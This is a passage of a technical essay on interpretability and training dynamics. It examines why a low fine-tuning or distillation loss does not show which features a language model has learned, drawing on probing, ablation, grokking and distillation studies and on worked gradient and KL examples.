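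Singh reports accuracy rather than loss curves. After two epochs on 10,000 training examples with a 99% capitalisation ratio, Llama misclassified only 7 of those examples. About 100 of them lacked the shortcut, and a model relying on capitals alone would have misclassified about half of those. Yet with standard fine-tuning on the same amount of data, Llama scored only 69.6% on new sentences without the shortcut. It had probably learned something about sentiment and memorised many of the exceptions.

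### Shortcut information that is present and shortcut information in use

Singh fitted two linear probes at each layer after every 10% of training, one for the correct label and one for the shortcut. Singh then measured the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. With the capitalisation shortcut at 99%, the similarity in the deeper layers rose early and then stayed between about 0.25 and 0.35. With speaker prefixes it stayed at about 0.15 or below, even though the probes' accuracy on the prefix was perfect or near-perfect.

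Singh concludes that a shortcut can be easy to read from hidden states without much affecting the answer, and that it does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction. The first point is sound because the prefix is part of the input text, so a probe can probably find it in any model that processes the text, whether or not the model uses it to answer.

The evidence for the second point is weaker. For Llama, the similarity was about the same with speaker prefixes as with word overlap, but removing the prefix lowered accuracy by 30 points and removing the overlap lowered it by 15. Singh also trained models with a penalty on the similarity. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by exactly 10.0 points in both models for capitalisation and for word overlap, but hardly changed for speaker prefixes. Four identical gains are surprising, and the main runs used a single random seed, so the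 result needs replication.

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a shortcut is to change the shortcut and keep everything else the same. For example, one could put "Speaker 2:" in front of a positive sentence and see whether the answer switches to negative. Singh removed the prefix instead of reversing it, but the drop in accuracy still shows that both models relied on it.

### Adapting an ability the model already has

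A pretrained model can probably distinguish upper case from lower case before fine-tuning on sentiment. To use capitalisation as a shortcut, it only has to connect that ability to the answer. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) studied this process in small transformers trained on artificial strings, whose pretrained abilities were known.

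In their main experiment, they took a model that had learned in pretraining to count letters in a string and fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding 1, so the loss can reach its minimum without the model ever counting b's. Held-out strings with the same pattern would not reveal this shortcut, but a string with three a's and seven b's would, because a model using the shortcut would answer 4 instead of 7.

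When pretraining had included very few examples of counting b, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings that kept the pattern. Jain and colleagues call the change a "wrapper", meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that remains intact. Three kinds of evidence support this:

- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, while accuracy on b's fell.
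- **Probing.** Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's hidden states, in most cases about as well as before fine-tuning.
- **Reverse fine-tuning.** When the researchers trained the model to count a's again, it took about 3,000 steps to become perfectly accurate. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's in pretraining took 4,500.

They found a similar pattern in models that write short English stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised this to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but the same training raised its rate only to 31%.

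Fine-tuning can also do more than add a wrapper. With a higher learning rate and a pattern that held in only some of the training strings, the model learned to count b's, which it had rarely done in pretraining. The wrapper result therefore depends on the training data and the learning rate. These models were also much simpler than the ones people usually fine-tune.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse in Llama-7B, a general-purpose language model. They gave the model sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", which stated the object in each of seven boxes, and tested whether it could name the object in one of them. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one without, were right 82% of the time, even though the arithmetic data had nothing to do with boxes.

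The researchers used a form of activation patching to find which attention heads do this task. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions. A set of 72 heads matched Llama-7B's full accuracy when the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages. The same 72 heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy in the two arithmetic models, which is 89% and 88% of the full models' accuracy. Random sets of the same size scored about 0–1%.

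These heads performed the same functions in all the models. Some located where the correct object was in the text, and others fetched it from there. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level. Fine-tuning had improved the existing method, but it had also added more heads to the circuits to do the same jobs. The arithmetic models' own circuits contained 175 heads. The study covers only one task, so it doesn't show how common this kind of reuse is.

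### When the pretrained representation is poor

Reuse depends on what the model learned in pretraining, and the pretraining loss is a poor measure of that. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The training text stated geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the generalisation test mixed cities from the two groups.

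The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data was 89%. But accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models scored no higher than 20.5%, the level above which Yang and Park count a model as generalising. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would have helped little, because only 2 of the 27 lowest were among the best 15.

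A separate version of the experiment tested whether the model's internal map of the cities was the cause by adding each city's true coordinates to the hidden states. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17% to 90%. Adding shuffled coordinates, which identified each city but put it in the wrong place, did not improve accuracy.

They also trained two poor models to match the hidden states of a good one, and kept this objective during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed groups rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's next-token probabilities left accuracy at about 7%. In Pythia-160M, an ordinary small language model, Yang and Park tested questions that combine two separately learned facts. Matching a better model's hidden states at a deep layer gave 40% accuracy, compared with 26% when they held the model close to its original hidden states. Accuracy improved only partially in both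 settings, but the improvement shows that the difference in representations was at least part of the cause.

Models with poor maps still fitted the fine-tuning task, apparently by changing their representations. When the researchers penalised such changes, accuracy on examples like the training data varied more between models, from 10% to 86%, and became a better predictor of accuracy on mixed groups. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the models that generalised best tended to be those whose weights changed least, so reuse went with better generalisation here.

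### Whether reuse counts as learning the concept

On one view, a model that adapts an existing ability has learned no new concept. Fine-tuning has only taught it when to use that ability, and the fall in loss shows that it has learned this. This view fits Jain and colleagues' definition, by which a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right value, whether or not the model outputs it. A pretrained model can therefore have the capability before fine-tuning lowers the loss. The distinction also matters in practice, because a small change added to an existing ability may be easy to remove, as the pruning results show.

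According to the other answer, only what the model does after fine-tuning matters. If the model represents the right variable, uses it and answers new inputs correctly, it meets the strongest standard for having learned a concept, regardless of when the representation formed. A person who learns to convert currencies uses multiplication they learned at school, and we still say they have learned to convert currencies.

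The two answers are compatible if one is about the training and the other about the model, because a fine-tuned model can have a concept that fine-tuning didn't teach it. To show that fine-tuning taught the concept, researchers need to run the same probes and interventions on the model before and after fine-tuning. In the modulo-50 task, a pretrained model might already be able to multiply two numbers, add 1 and take the remainder. If fine-tuning leads it to do this twice, using the intermediate value 14 to reach 43, it has learned a two-step procedure made of familiar steps.

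On either view, the model that counts a's and adds 1 has not learned to count b's. Jain and colleagues call its existing ability "weakly relevant" to the new task, because using it gives correct answers on the fine-tuning data but not on the full range of inputs. A "strongly relevant" ability would give correct answers on both. The fine-tuning loss can be equally low in the two cases, and only strings in which the number of b's is not one more than the number of a's show which kind the model is using.

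## Why the loss does not determine which features a model has

Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities that the model outputs, so two models that give every target token the same probability have the same loss, whatever features they contain. For example, a model that counts a's and adds 1 can have the same training loss as one that counts b's. Once the probabilities of the target tokens in the training examples are close to 1, the loss causes almost no further change in the hidden states.

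### The gradient at the final hidden state

Let $h$ be the final hidden state at the position just before the target token. The output matrix $U$ has one row $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model computes a score, or logit, $z_v = u_v \cdot h$ for each token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $q_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. If the correct token is $y$, the loss is

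$$L = -\ln q_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

Raising $z_v$ slightly changes the second term by $q_v$ times as much, and it changes the first term only if $v$ is the correct token. The derivative is therefore $q_y - 1$ for the correct token and $q_v$ for every other token, which is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Because the logits are $Uh$, the chain rule multiplies these differences by the transpose of $U$:

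$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = U^\top (q - e_y) = \sum_v q_v u_v - u_y$$

Here $e_y$ is the target written as a vector, with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the first form of the gradient, and *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the second. In the second form, gradient descent moves the hidden state $h$ towards the correct token's row and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. For the inputs 7, 9, 3 in the modulo-50 task, it moves $h$ towards the row for 43. The row for the intermediate state, 14, appears in the formula only as one of the wrong answers.

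The gradient also equals the sum of $q_v(u_v - u_y)$ over the wrong tokens, so its length is at most $1 - q_y$ times the largest distance between the correct token's row and any other. The factor $1 - q_y$ is 0.98 at chance level and 0.02 when the loss on the answer is 0.02 nats. Backpropagation computes the gradients for earlier layers and positions, including any latent tokens, by multiplying this vector by further matrices, so if the vector is zero, those gradients are zero too.

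Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so in practice the gradient becomes very small but doesn't reach zero. If the same context has several continuations in the data, the gradients for individual examples stay large, but they average to zero when the model's probabilities match the data's.

### Equal loss with different hidden states

Suppose we rotate every final hidden state by a matrix $R$ and rotate the output matrix to match:

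$$h' = Rh, \qquad U' = UR^\top, \qquad U'h' = UR^\top R h = Uh$$

The logits for each input stay the same, so the loss does too, although almost every entry of the hidden state may have changed. We can do the same to a whole transformer by rotating every matrix that writes to the residual stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, provided the normalisation layers treat all directions alike.

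This rotation removes no feature. If a direction $d$ encoded $s_2 = 14$ before, $Rd$ encodes it afterwards, and a linear probe trained on the new hidden states will be as accurate as one trained on the old. Only a probe trained on the first model and reused unchanged would fail. Rotation therefore shows that models with equal loss can encode the same feature in different directions, but it doesn't show that they can have different features.

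One theorem seems to contradict the stronger claim. *All or None* (2024) reviews and extends results showing that if two models always give the same next-token probabilities, their final hidden states are equal up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe would then find the same information in both. The basic result assumes that the two models' hidden states are the same size and that their representations are diverse enough, which roughly means that they vary in every direction of the space.

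Two models with equal loss can still have different features, because the theorem requires the same probabilities for every context, and equal loss only means an equal average on one set of text. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output distributions have a small KL divergence but whose representations are highly dissimilar, related by a non-linear transformation. The diversity condition can also fail in small tasks. A vocabulary of 60 tokens would be enough for the modulo-50 task, and with 60 output rows, the output can depend on at most 60 independent directions of a 256-entry hidden state. The hidden state could take any values along the other 196 directions without affecting the output.

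Most importantly, the theorem is about the final hidden state, but a value such as 14 would normally appear in an earlier layer or a latent token. A network that uses the multiplied-out formula could therefore give the same probabilities as a two-step network on every input, and so have the same loss on any dataset, without representing $s_2$.

### Labels that need only part of a variable

Even a network that does compute in two steps may not need the whole intermediate value. In the modulo-50 task, the final step multiplies $s_2$ by $x_3$ and adds 1. How much of $s_2$ affects the answer depends on which factors $x_3$ shares with 50:

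| Value of $x_3$ | How many of the 49 values | What the answer depends on | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd, not a multiple of 5 | 20 | All of $s_2$ | 50 |
| Even, not a multiple of 5 | 20 | $s_2$ modulo 25 | 25 |
| 5, 15, 35, 45 | 4 | $s_2$ modulo 10 | 10 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 4 | $s_2$ modulo 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 1 | Whether $s_2$ is odd or even | 2 |

If $x_3$ is always 10 in the training data, intermediate states of 14, 19 and 24 all lead to the answer 41. A network that maps all three to the same hidden state produces the same probabilities for each, and because the target is also the same, it gets the same gradient. No term in the loss separates the three cases, so the loss can approach zero even if the network represents only the remainder of $s_2$ after division by 5.

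A probe trained to identify all fifty values would then be right only about 10% of the time if the values were equally common. The network would have learned everything about the intermediate state that the training answers required, but the probe's low accuracy could easily be mistaken for a failure to learn that state. Similarly, once a shortcut predicts the label, learning the intended concept does little to reduce the loss. The same reasoning applies to latent reasoning on tasks whose intermediate values can be compressed.

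But the loss doesn't penalise unneeded distinctions either. A pretrained model that already distinguishes 14 from 19 may still do so after fine-tuning, because the gradient doesn't push it to merge them. A feature's presence in a fine-tuned model is therefore not good evidence that the fine-tuning task required it.

### Features that form before the loss falls

Experiments show that loss and features not only can but do change at different times during training, and that either can change first. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on ten tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and searching a graph. Across 18,544 training runs with different amounts of computation, validation loss often fell slowly for a long time and then suddenly. On binary addition, it stayed roughly constant and then dropped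 to near zero. No model saw any training example twice, so the models were not memorising first and generalising later.

Standard algorithms for these tasks have known intermediate values, such as the carry in addition. Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these values, using 10,000 examples held out from the model's training and a separate probe for each layer and token position. Their baseline was a set of probes on the same network with random weights. For several tasks, the probes on the trained network predicted intermediate values better than the baseline before the loss began its sharp fall, and Naidu and colleagues call the features detected at this stage "quiet features".

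To test whether the models used the features, they shifted each hidden state just far enough along the probe's direction that the probe gave 50% to each answer. If the probe's direction is $w$ and its offset is $b$, the new hidden state is

$$h^* = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In addition, they removed either the carry or the "first operand", the next bit of the first number. Accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

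| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 |
| First operand | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 |

Removing the carry in multiplication caused a 20.3-point drop, and removing the queue of vertices still to visit in breadth-first search caused a 43.6-point drop. In 16-bit addition, the model evidently didn't need the first operand in the form the probe could read.

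A 2025 version of the paper, by Naidu and colleagues, reports the same ablations as changes in loss. Removing the carry from 16-bit addition raised the test loss from below 10⁻⁹ to only 0.031. Each answer has 17 bits and an end marker, so many answers can have at least one wrong bit even when the mean loss per token is small.

These models had almost zero loss before the ablation, so the results show that a finished model needs the carry, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later fall in loss. For many quiet features, the probes became less accurate again after the transition, which may mean that the models replaced the early representation with another. A flat average could also hide some progress, because going from guessing to certainty on one bit lowers the mean loss over 18 tokens by only 0.04 nats, and the probes found the carries for the early bits first.

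All these models started from random weights. A pretrained model already has many features, so we should expect long plateaus less often in fine-tuning, except perhaps when a task needs an intermediate value that the model didn't learn to compute in pretraining. The experiments don't test this, but they do give us reason not to conclude from a flat loss that a model is learning nothing.

### Features that form after the training loss has converged

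Training can also keep changing a model after it fits every example. One reason is weight decay, a standard part of many training programs, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step regardless of the loss.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows this effect in a model that has only two weights, $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The squared error is zero whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The model first reaches weights of about (0, 2), which fit the example but give 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of nearly zero loss to about (1, 1), where the sum of their squares is 2 instead of 4, and the model adds correctly. The training loss becomes very low after about ten steps, but the test loss takes a few hundred steps to do so. With weaker decay, the model stays closer to zero training loss but takes longer to generalise.

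This is a small example of grokking, which researchers first saw in larger networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces it to work by Power and colleagues in 2022 on small algorithmic datasets, where weight decay was essential. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition and found that networks solve it with a few Fourier components. In effect, such a network represents each number as an angle on several circles, and adding angles wraps round just as modular addition does. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), earlier work had shown this circuit forming while the training loss was flat.

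The delay can be long. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), a small network learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 possible pairs. It fitted all 158 training pairs after about 400 steps, but accuracy on the other pairs passed 50% only after about 7,000 steps and 90% after about 10,500. The experiment used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Its initial weights were also five times their usual size, which encourages the network to memorise first.

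Fitting the training set doesn't guarantee that this later stage follows. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with several learning rules. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation eventually generalised, while those trained with sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. According to the paper, weight decay normally removes weight along directions that don't affect the training outputs, but a learning signal that is not a true loss gradient can keep weight there. A sign-based update stays the same size however small the gradient becomes, so it could easily have this effect.

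Whether grokking needs weight decay is disputed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, in its theoretical model, delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) trained a two-layer network on 80% of the examples in a modular addition task, and it generalised with no weight decay. Training on so many of the examples may have made the task easier than in the original experiments. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay generalised, but its test accuracy later collapsed. With a small amount of weight decay, accuracy stayed near its peak. So weight decay seems to be one cause of the later changes, and often what makes them last. Another possible cause is the small gradient that remains after a network fits its data, which can add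 up over thousands of steps.

These are small networks trained from scratch, and the effect is probably much weaker in ordinary fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.01, the common AdamW optimiser removes one millionth of each weight per step, or about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. The predicted rate in the modulo-17 experiment was about 0.06% per step, which over 10,000 steps would shrink a weight to about 0.25% of its original size if the loss gradient did not counteract the decay. In LoRA, weight decay shrinks only the correction $BA$, so it moves the model back towards its pretrained weights. An unusually long fine-tuning run might still change a model's features after its training loss has levelled off, but the grokking results give little reason to expect this after a few epochs.

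### Information that the answer does not use

Evidence from pretrained and fine-tuned language models shows that a feature can also be present without affecting the output in the expected way. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and asked whether each was true. The test used 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement. Laubrock compared the models' relative preference for "True" over "False" with the results of linear probes on the hidden state where the model forms its answer.

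The measure was $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative if false statements tend to get more support than true ones. The maximum for this number of pairs was 4.54, and the probes reached it in all six base models. The models' own answers were much more varied:

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
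| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models put most of their probability on words other than "True" and "False". In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock concludes that these base models represented whether the statements were true and that fine-tuning trained them to use that information.

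The probe result has a simpler possible explanation. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together. A probe can therefore separate true from false by detecting whether they match and reversing the sign, even if the model has never combined that information with the negation. Laubrock's control supports this explanation. A probe trained on statements without "not" separated the negated ones in the wrong direction before fine-tuning in both OLMo 2 (−1.28) and Apertus (−1.43), and in the right direction afterward (+0.69 and +3.05). The base models had enough information to answer the question, but they may not have had a truth feature that accounted for negation.

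Fine-tuning changed more than the final step. When Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, the states at the statement itself accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, they never accounted for more than 23%, and the change appeared mainly at the positions after the statement. Probe accuracy was at its maximum before and after fine-tuning in both models, so it alone would not have revealed the change.

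A training experiment gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can change how a model uses existing information. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added questions about whether a human or an AI wrote a German news text. On new news texts, $d'$ was 4.28 with correct labels, 0.13 with random labels and −0.30 without the added questions, while probe results at the text positions changed little. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies could also separate human from AI texts in Laubrock's other collections, so the words already contained the information needed to tell them apart. The model mainly had to learn which cues went with which answer. What it learned did not carry over to short chat messages, where the same training lowered $d'$ to −0.58.

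Facts that a model learns during fine-tuning can be similarly hard to retrieve. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with one fact per sentence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half. They trained one version on all the biographies first and then on the questions, and another on the two mixed together.

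The two-stage model and the mixed model both completed at least 97% of the facts when the prompt was in the form of a biography, and both answered at least 98% of the training questions correctly. Their performance on the training data was almost the same. On questions about the other 5,000 people, however, the two-stage model was right 35.9% of the time and the mixed model 74.7%. The two-stage model recalled 78.9% of birth dates, which came first in each biography, but only 16.4% of employers, which came fifth.

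Zhang and colleagues used probes to look for the reason. In the two-stage model, a probe that could extract a person's job from the hidden states for a question worked much less well on the hidden states for a full biography. Shortening the biography to the one relevant sentence removed most of the mismatch. The model had apparently tied the later facts to the long text before them, which was missing from the questions. The March 2026 paper had not been peer reviewed, but its main comparison is simple and the difference is large. In this kind of fine-tuning, people are likely to take a low training loss as evidence that the model has learned the new facts.

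### Similar loss with different features

A model can represent a feature before its output uses it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open language models. After a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", not "is". By step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state of the 6.9-billion-parameter model could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's choice between the verbs was still at chance, because the rows of its output matrix didn't yet separate the verbs along the direction that encoded number.

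He and colleagues then trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same data, but varied the output matrix's learning rate. At four times the normal rate, the median feature in the output matrix peaked at step 32 instead of step 64, and at a quarter of the normal rate it peaked at step 128. Early in training, the losses of the fastest and slowest versions differed by 2.08 nats, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another.

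The experiment shows that models can reach similar losses even when their features become usable at different times. It doesn't show that the finished models had different features, and a loss gap of 0.06 nats is not necessarily negligible. The delay also matters less in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model's output matrix has already developed. New tokens added to the vocabulary might be an exception, because their rows have to be learned from scratch.

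Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gives clearer evidence that models can end up with different representations. In a set-up like Yang and Park's, Park trained separate small transformers from scratch on each of seven geometric tasks about cities. Six of the tasks could be learned alone, and the models trained on them all reached high accuracy but arranged the cities differently. A model trained on distances placed them along thread-like structures, while one trained on angles formed a two-dimensional surface. Models trained on the same task with different random seeds also varied considerably.

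When Park trained models on two or three tasks at once, their representations became more alike, even if the models had no task in common. We would expect this from the argument about partial variables, since a representation used for several kinds of question has to preserve more about each city. But linear probes could recover coordinates from most of the single-task models too. The tasks had a clearer effect on how the models represented location than on whether they represented it.

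Park also took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on data that introduced 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on distance questions, the model could use the new cities to answer those questions but not the other six kinds. Fine-tuning on angle questions improved its performance on all the tasks. Park then fine-tuned models on pairs of tasks and used a probe trained on the original cities to locate the new ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance. When the new cities were present from the start of pretraining, the probe located them as well as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors. Fine-tuning on distances had taught the model to answer distance questions about the new cities without adding them to the representation of locations it used for the other tasks.

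## What a distillation loss measures

In cross-entropy training, the target at each position is a single token. In distillation, it can be the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, or one of the teacher's hidden states. Either target contains far more information than a single token, so a student has fewer ways to reach zero loss. But students rarely reach zero, and a student can lack a concept and still have a loss only slightly above zero.

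### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Output matching compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token. Training programs often soften both sets of probabilities first, by dividing the logits $z_v$ by a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even. If a teacher's logits for three tokens are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at temperature 1, but 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at temperature 4. The teacher's preferences among unlikely tokens then count for more in the loss. With $q_\tau$ as the student's softened probabilities, the usual loss is

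$$L_{\text{output}} = \tau^2 \sum_v p_\tau(v) \ln \frac{p_\tau(v)}{q_\tau(v)}$$

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) explains why the loss is multiplied by $\tau^2$. The gradients from softened targets shrink as $1/\tau^2$, so without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between this loss and any cross-entropy on the true answers.

Temperature can matter a great deal for small students. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into smaller ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on mathematics rose from 65.1% at temperature 1 to 66.9% at temperature 2. At temperature 5, a 0.5-billion-parameter student scored only 8.3%.

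The KL divergence is zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. Unlike cross-entropy on ordinary text, it has a known minimum, so a loss of 0.5 nats means the student does not yet match the teacher. Matching the teacher is useful only if the teacher is right. If a teacher judges sentiment by the speaker prefix, a student has to give the same mistaken answers to reach zero.

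People who distil a proprietary model often have only its text, so they train on that with ordinary cross-entropy. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes that this leads to the same objective as training on the teacher's full distribution, because the sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of that distribution. The loss then includes the teacher's entropy, so its floor is no longer zero.

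### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The formula above is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL weights it by the student's:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Suppose a teacher gives probability 0.4995 to each of two good words and 0.001 to a bad one. A narrow student nearly always picks the same good word, while a broad student uses both but picks the bad word a fifth of the time:

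| Student | First good word | Second good word | Bad word | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |
| Broad | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The broad student is closer to the teacher when measured by forward KL, and the narrow student is closer when measured by reverse KL. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL strongly penalises outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability but puts little direct penalty on alternatives that the student never produces. A student can therefore have a fairly low reverse KL while missing half of what the teacher does.

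*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding forward KL wherever the teacher's probabilities are spread over many tokens. It reports gains on six sets of mathematics problems in Pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. The gains were 1.37 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, 2.39 for a 1.7-billion one and 5.05 for a 4-billion one.

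Reverse KL is common in on-policy distillation, where the student writes a response and each token is scored with the teacher's probabilities. This reduces exposure bias because the student trains on the kind of text it produces. Computing the divergence over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many programs use only the student's most probable tokens, or only the token $y_t$ that the student sampled. With only the sampled token, the loss is $\ln q(y_t) - \ln p(y_t)$. This can be negative for a single token, but on average it equals the reverse KL (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*).

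The loss on the answer token is a useful check in ordinary fine-tuning, but it can be misleading in on-policy distillation, because the teacher scores the answer given the student's own reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic and answered wrongly. The loss was high where the reasoning began to go wrong, but not at the final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

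### Matching hidden states

Hidden-state matching compares vectors instead of probabilities. Let $h$ be the teacher's hidden state and $\hat{h}$ the student's, each with $d$ coordinates. Three common distances are

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\hat{h}_i - h_i|, \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\hat{h}_i - h_i)^2, \qquad L_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\hat{h}\cdot h}{\lVert\hat{h}\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

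The second is the mean squared error. *LM-SPT* (2025), a paper on speech models, points out that cosine distance penalises only differences in direction, while squared error also penalises differences in length. A student hidden state that is twice as long as the teacher's but points the same way has a cosine distance of zero.

Trainers must also choose which layers and positions to compare. *GoiBERT* (2026) matches every layer of a small Vietnamese model to a layer of its teacher. The teacher's hidden states have 768 coordinates and the student's have a different number, so a trainable linear projection converts one size to the other. *MTA* (2026) compares only selected layers and tokens. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) combines cosine distance at every student layer with cross-entropy and KL divergence.

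If the L1 or L2 loss is exactly zero, the student's hidden states equal the teacher's on these inputs, after projection if one is used, so any linear probe that works on the teacher's states also works on the student's. A small positive loss doesn't guarantee this, because an average doesn't show which coordinates contain the errors. A low loss on hidden states or probabilities shows only that the student closely matches this teacher on average, on these inputs and at the places compared.

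### A lower loss without the concept

Suppose a teacher's hidden state has 768 coordinates, each divided by its standard deviation over the training inputs. Four of them are 1 when $s_2$ in the modulo-50 task is even and −1 when it is odd. Even and odd values are equally common in the data.

Student A doesn't represent this concept. It always puts 0 in the four coordinates, so it misses each by 1.0, but it matches the other 764 to within 0.01. Student B is off by 0.05 in every coordinate, which still leaves its four concept coordinates close to 1 or −1. Their mean L1 losses are

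$$L_1(A) = \frac{4 \times 1.0 + 764 \times 0.01}{768} \approx 0.015, \qquad L_1(B) = 0.05$$

Student A has less than a third of student B's loss, although only B has the concept.

This result assumes that the concept occupies a small share of the coordinates and that the loss is L1. The four errors of 1.0 add up to a distance of 2 in the 768-dimensional space. If the concept lay along a direction spread evenly over all the coordinates, missing it by the same distance would put every coordinate off by $2/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.072. Student A's L1 loss would then be higher than B's:

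| Student | Mean L1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A, concept in 4 coordinates | 0.015 | 0.0053 |
| A, concept spread over all 768 | 0.07 | 0.0053 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Squared error ranks the students correctly here because it penalises large errors more heavily, and the way the concept is spread across coordinates makes no difference. But missing the concept still adds little to the loss. If B's errors were 0.08 instead of 0.05, its squared error would be 0.0064 and A would again have the lower loss. If errors are measured in raw values instead of standard deviations, coordinates that vary a lot dominate the average, so missing a concept stored in coordinates that vary little adds even less.

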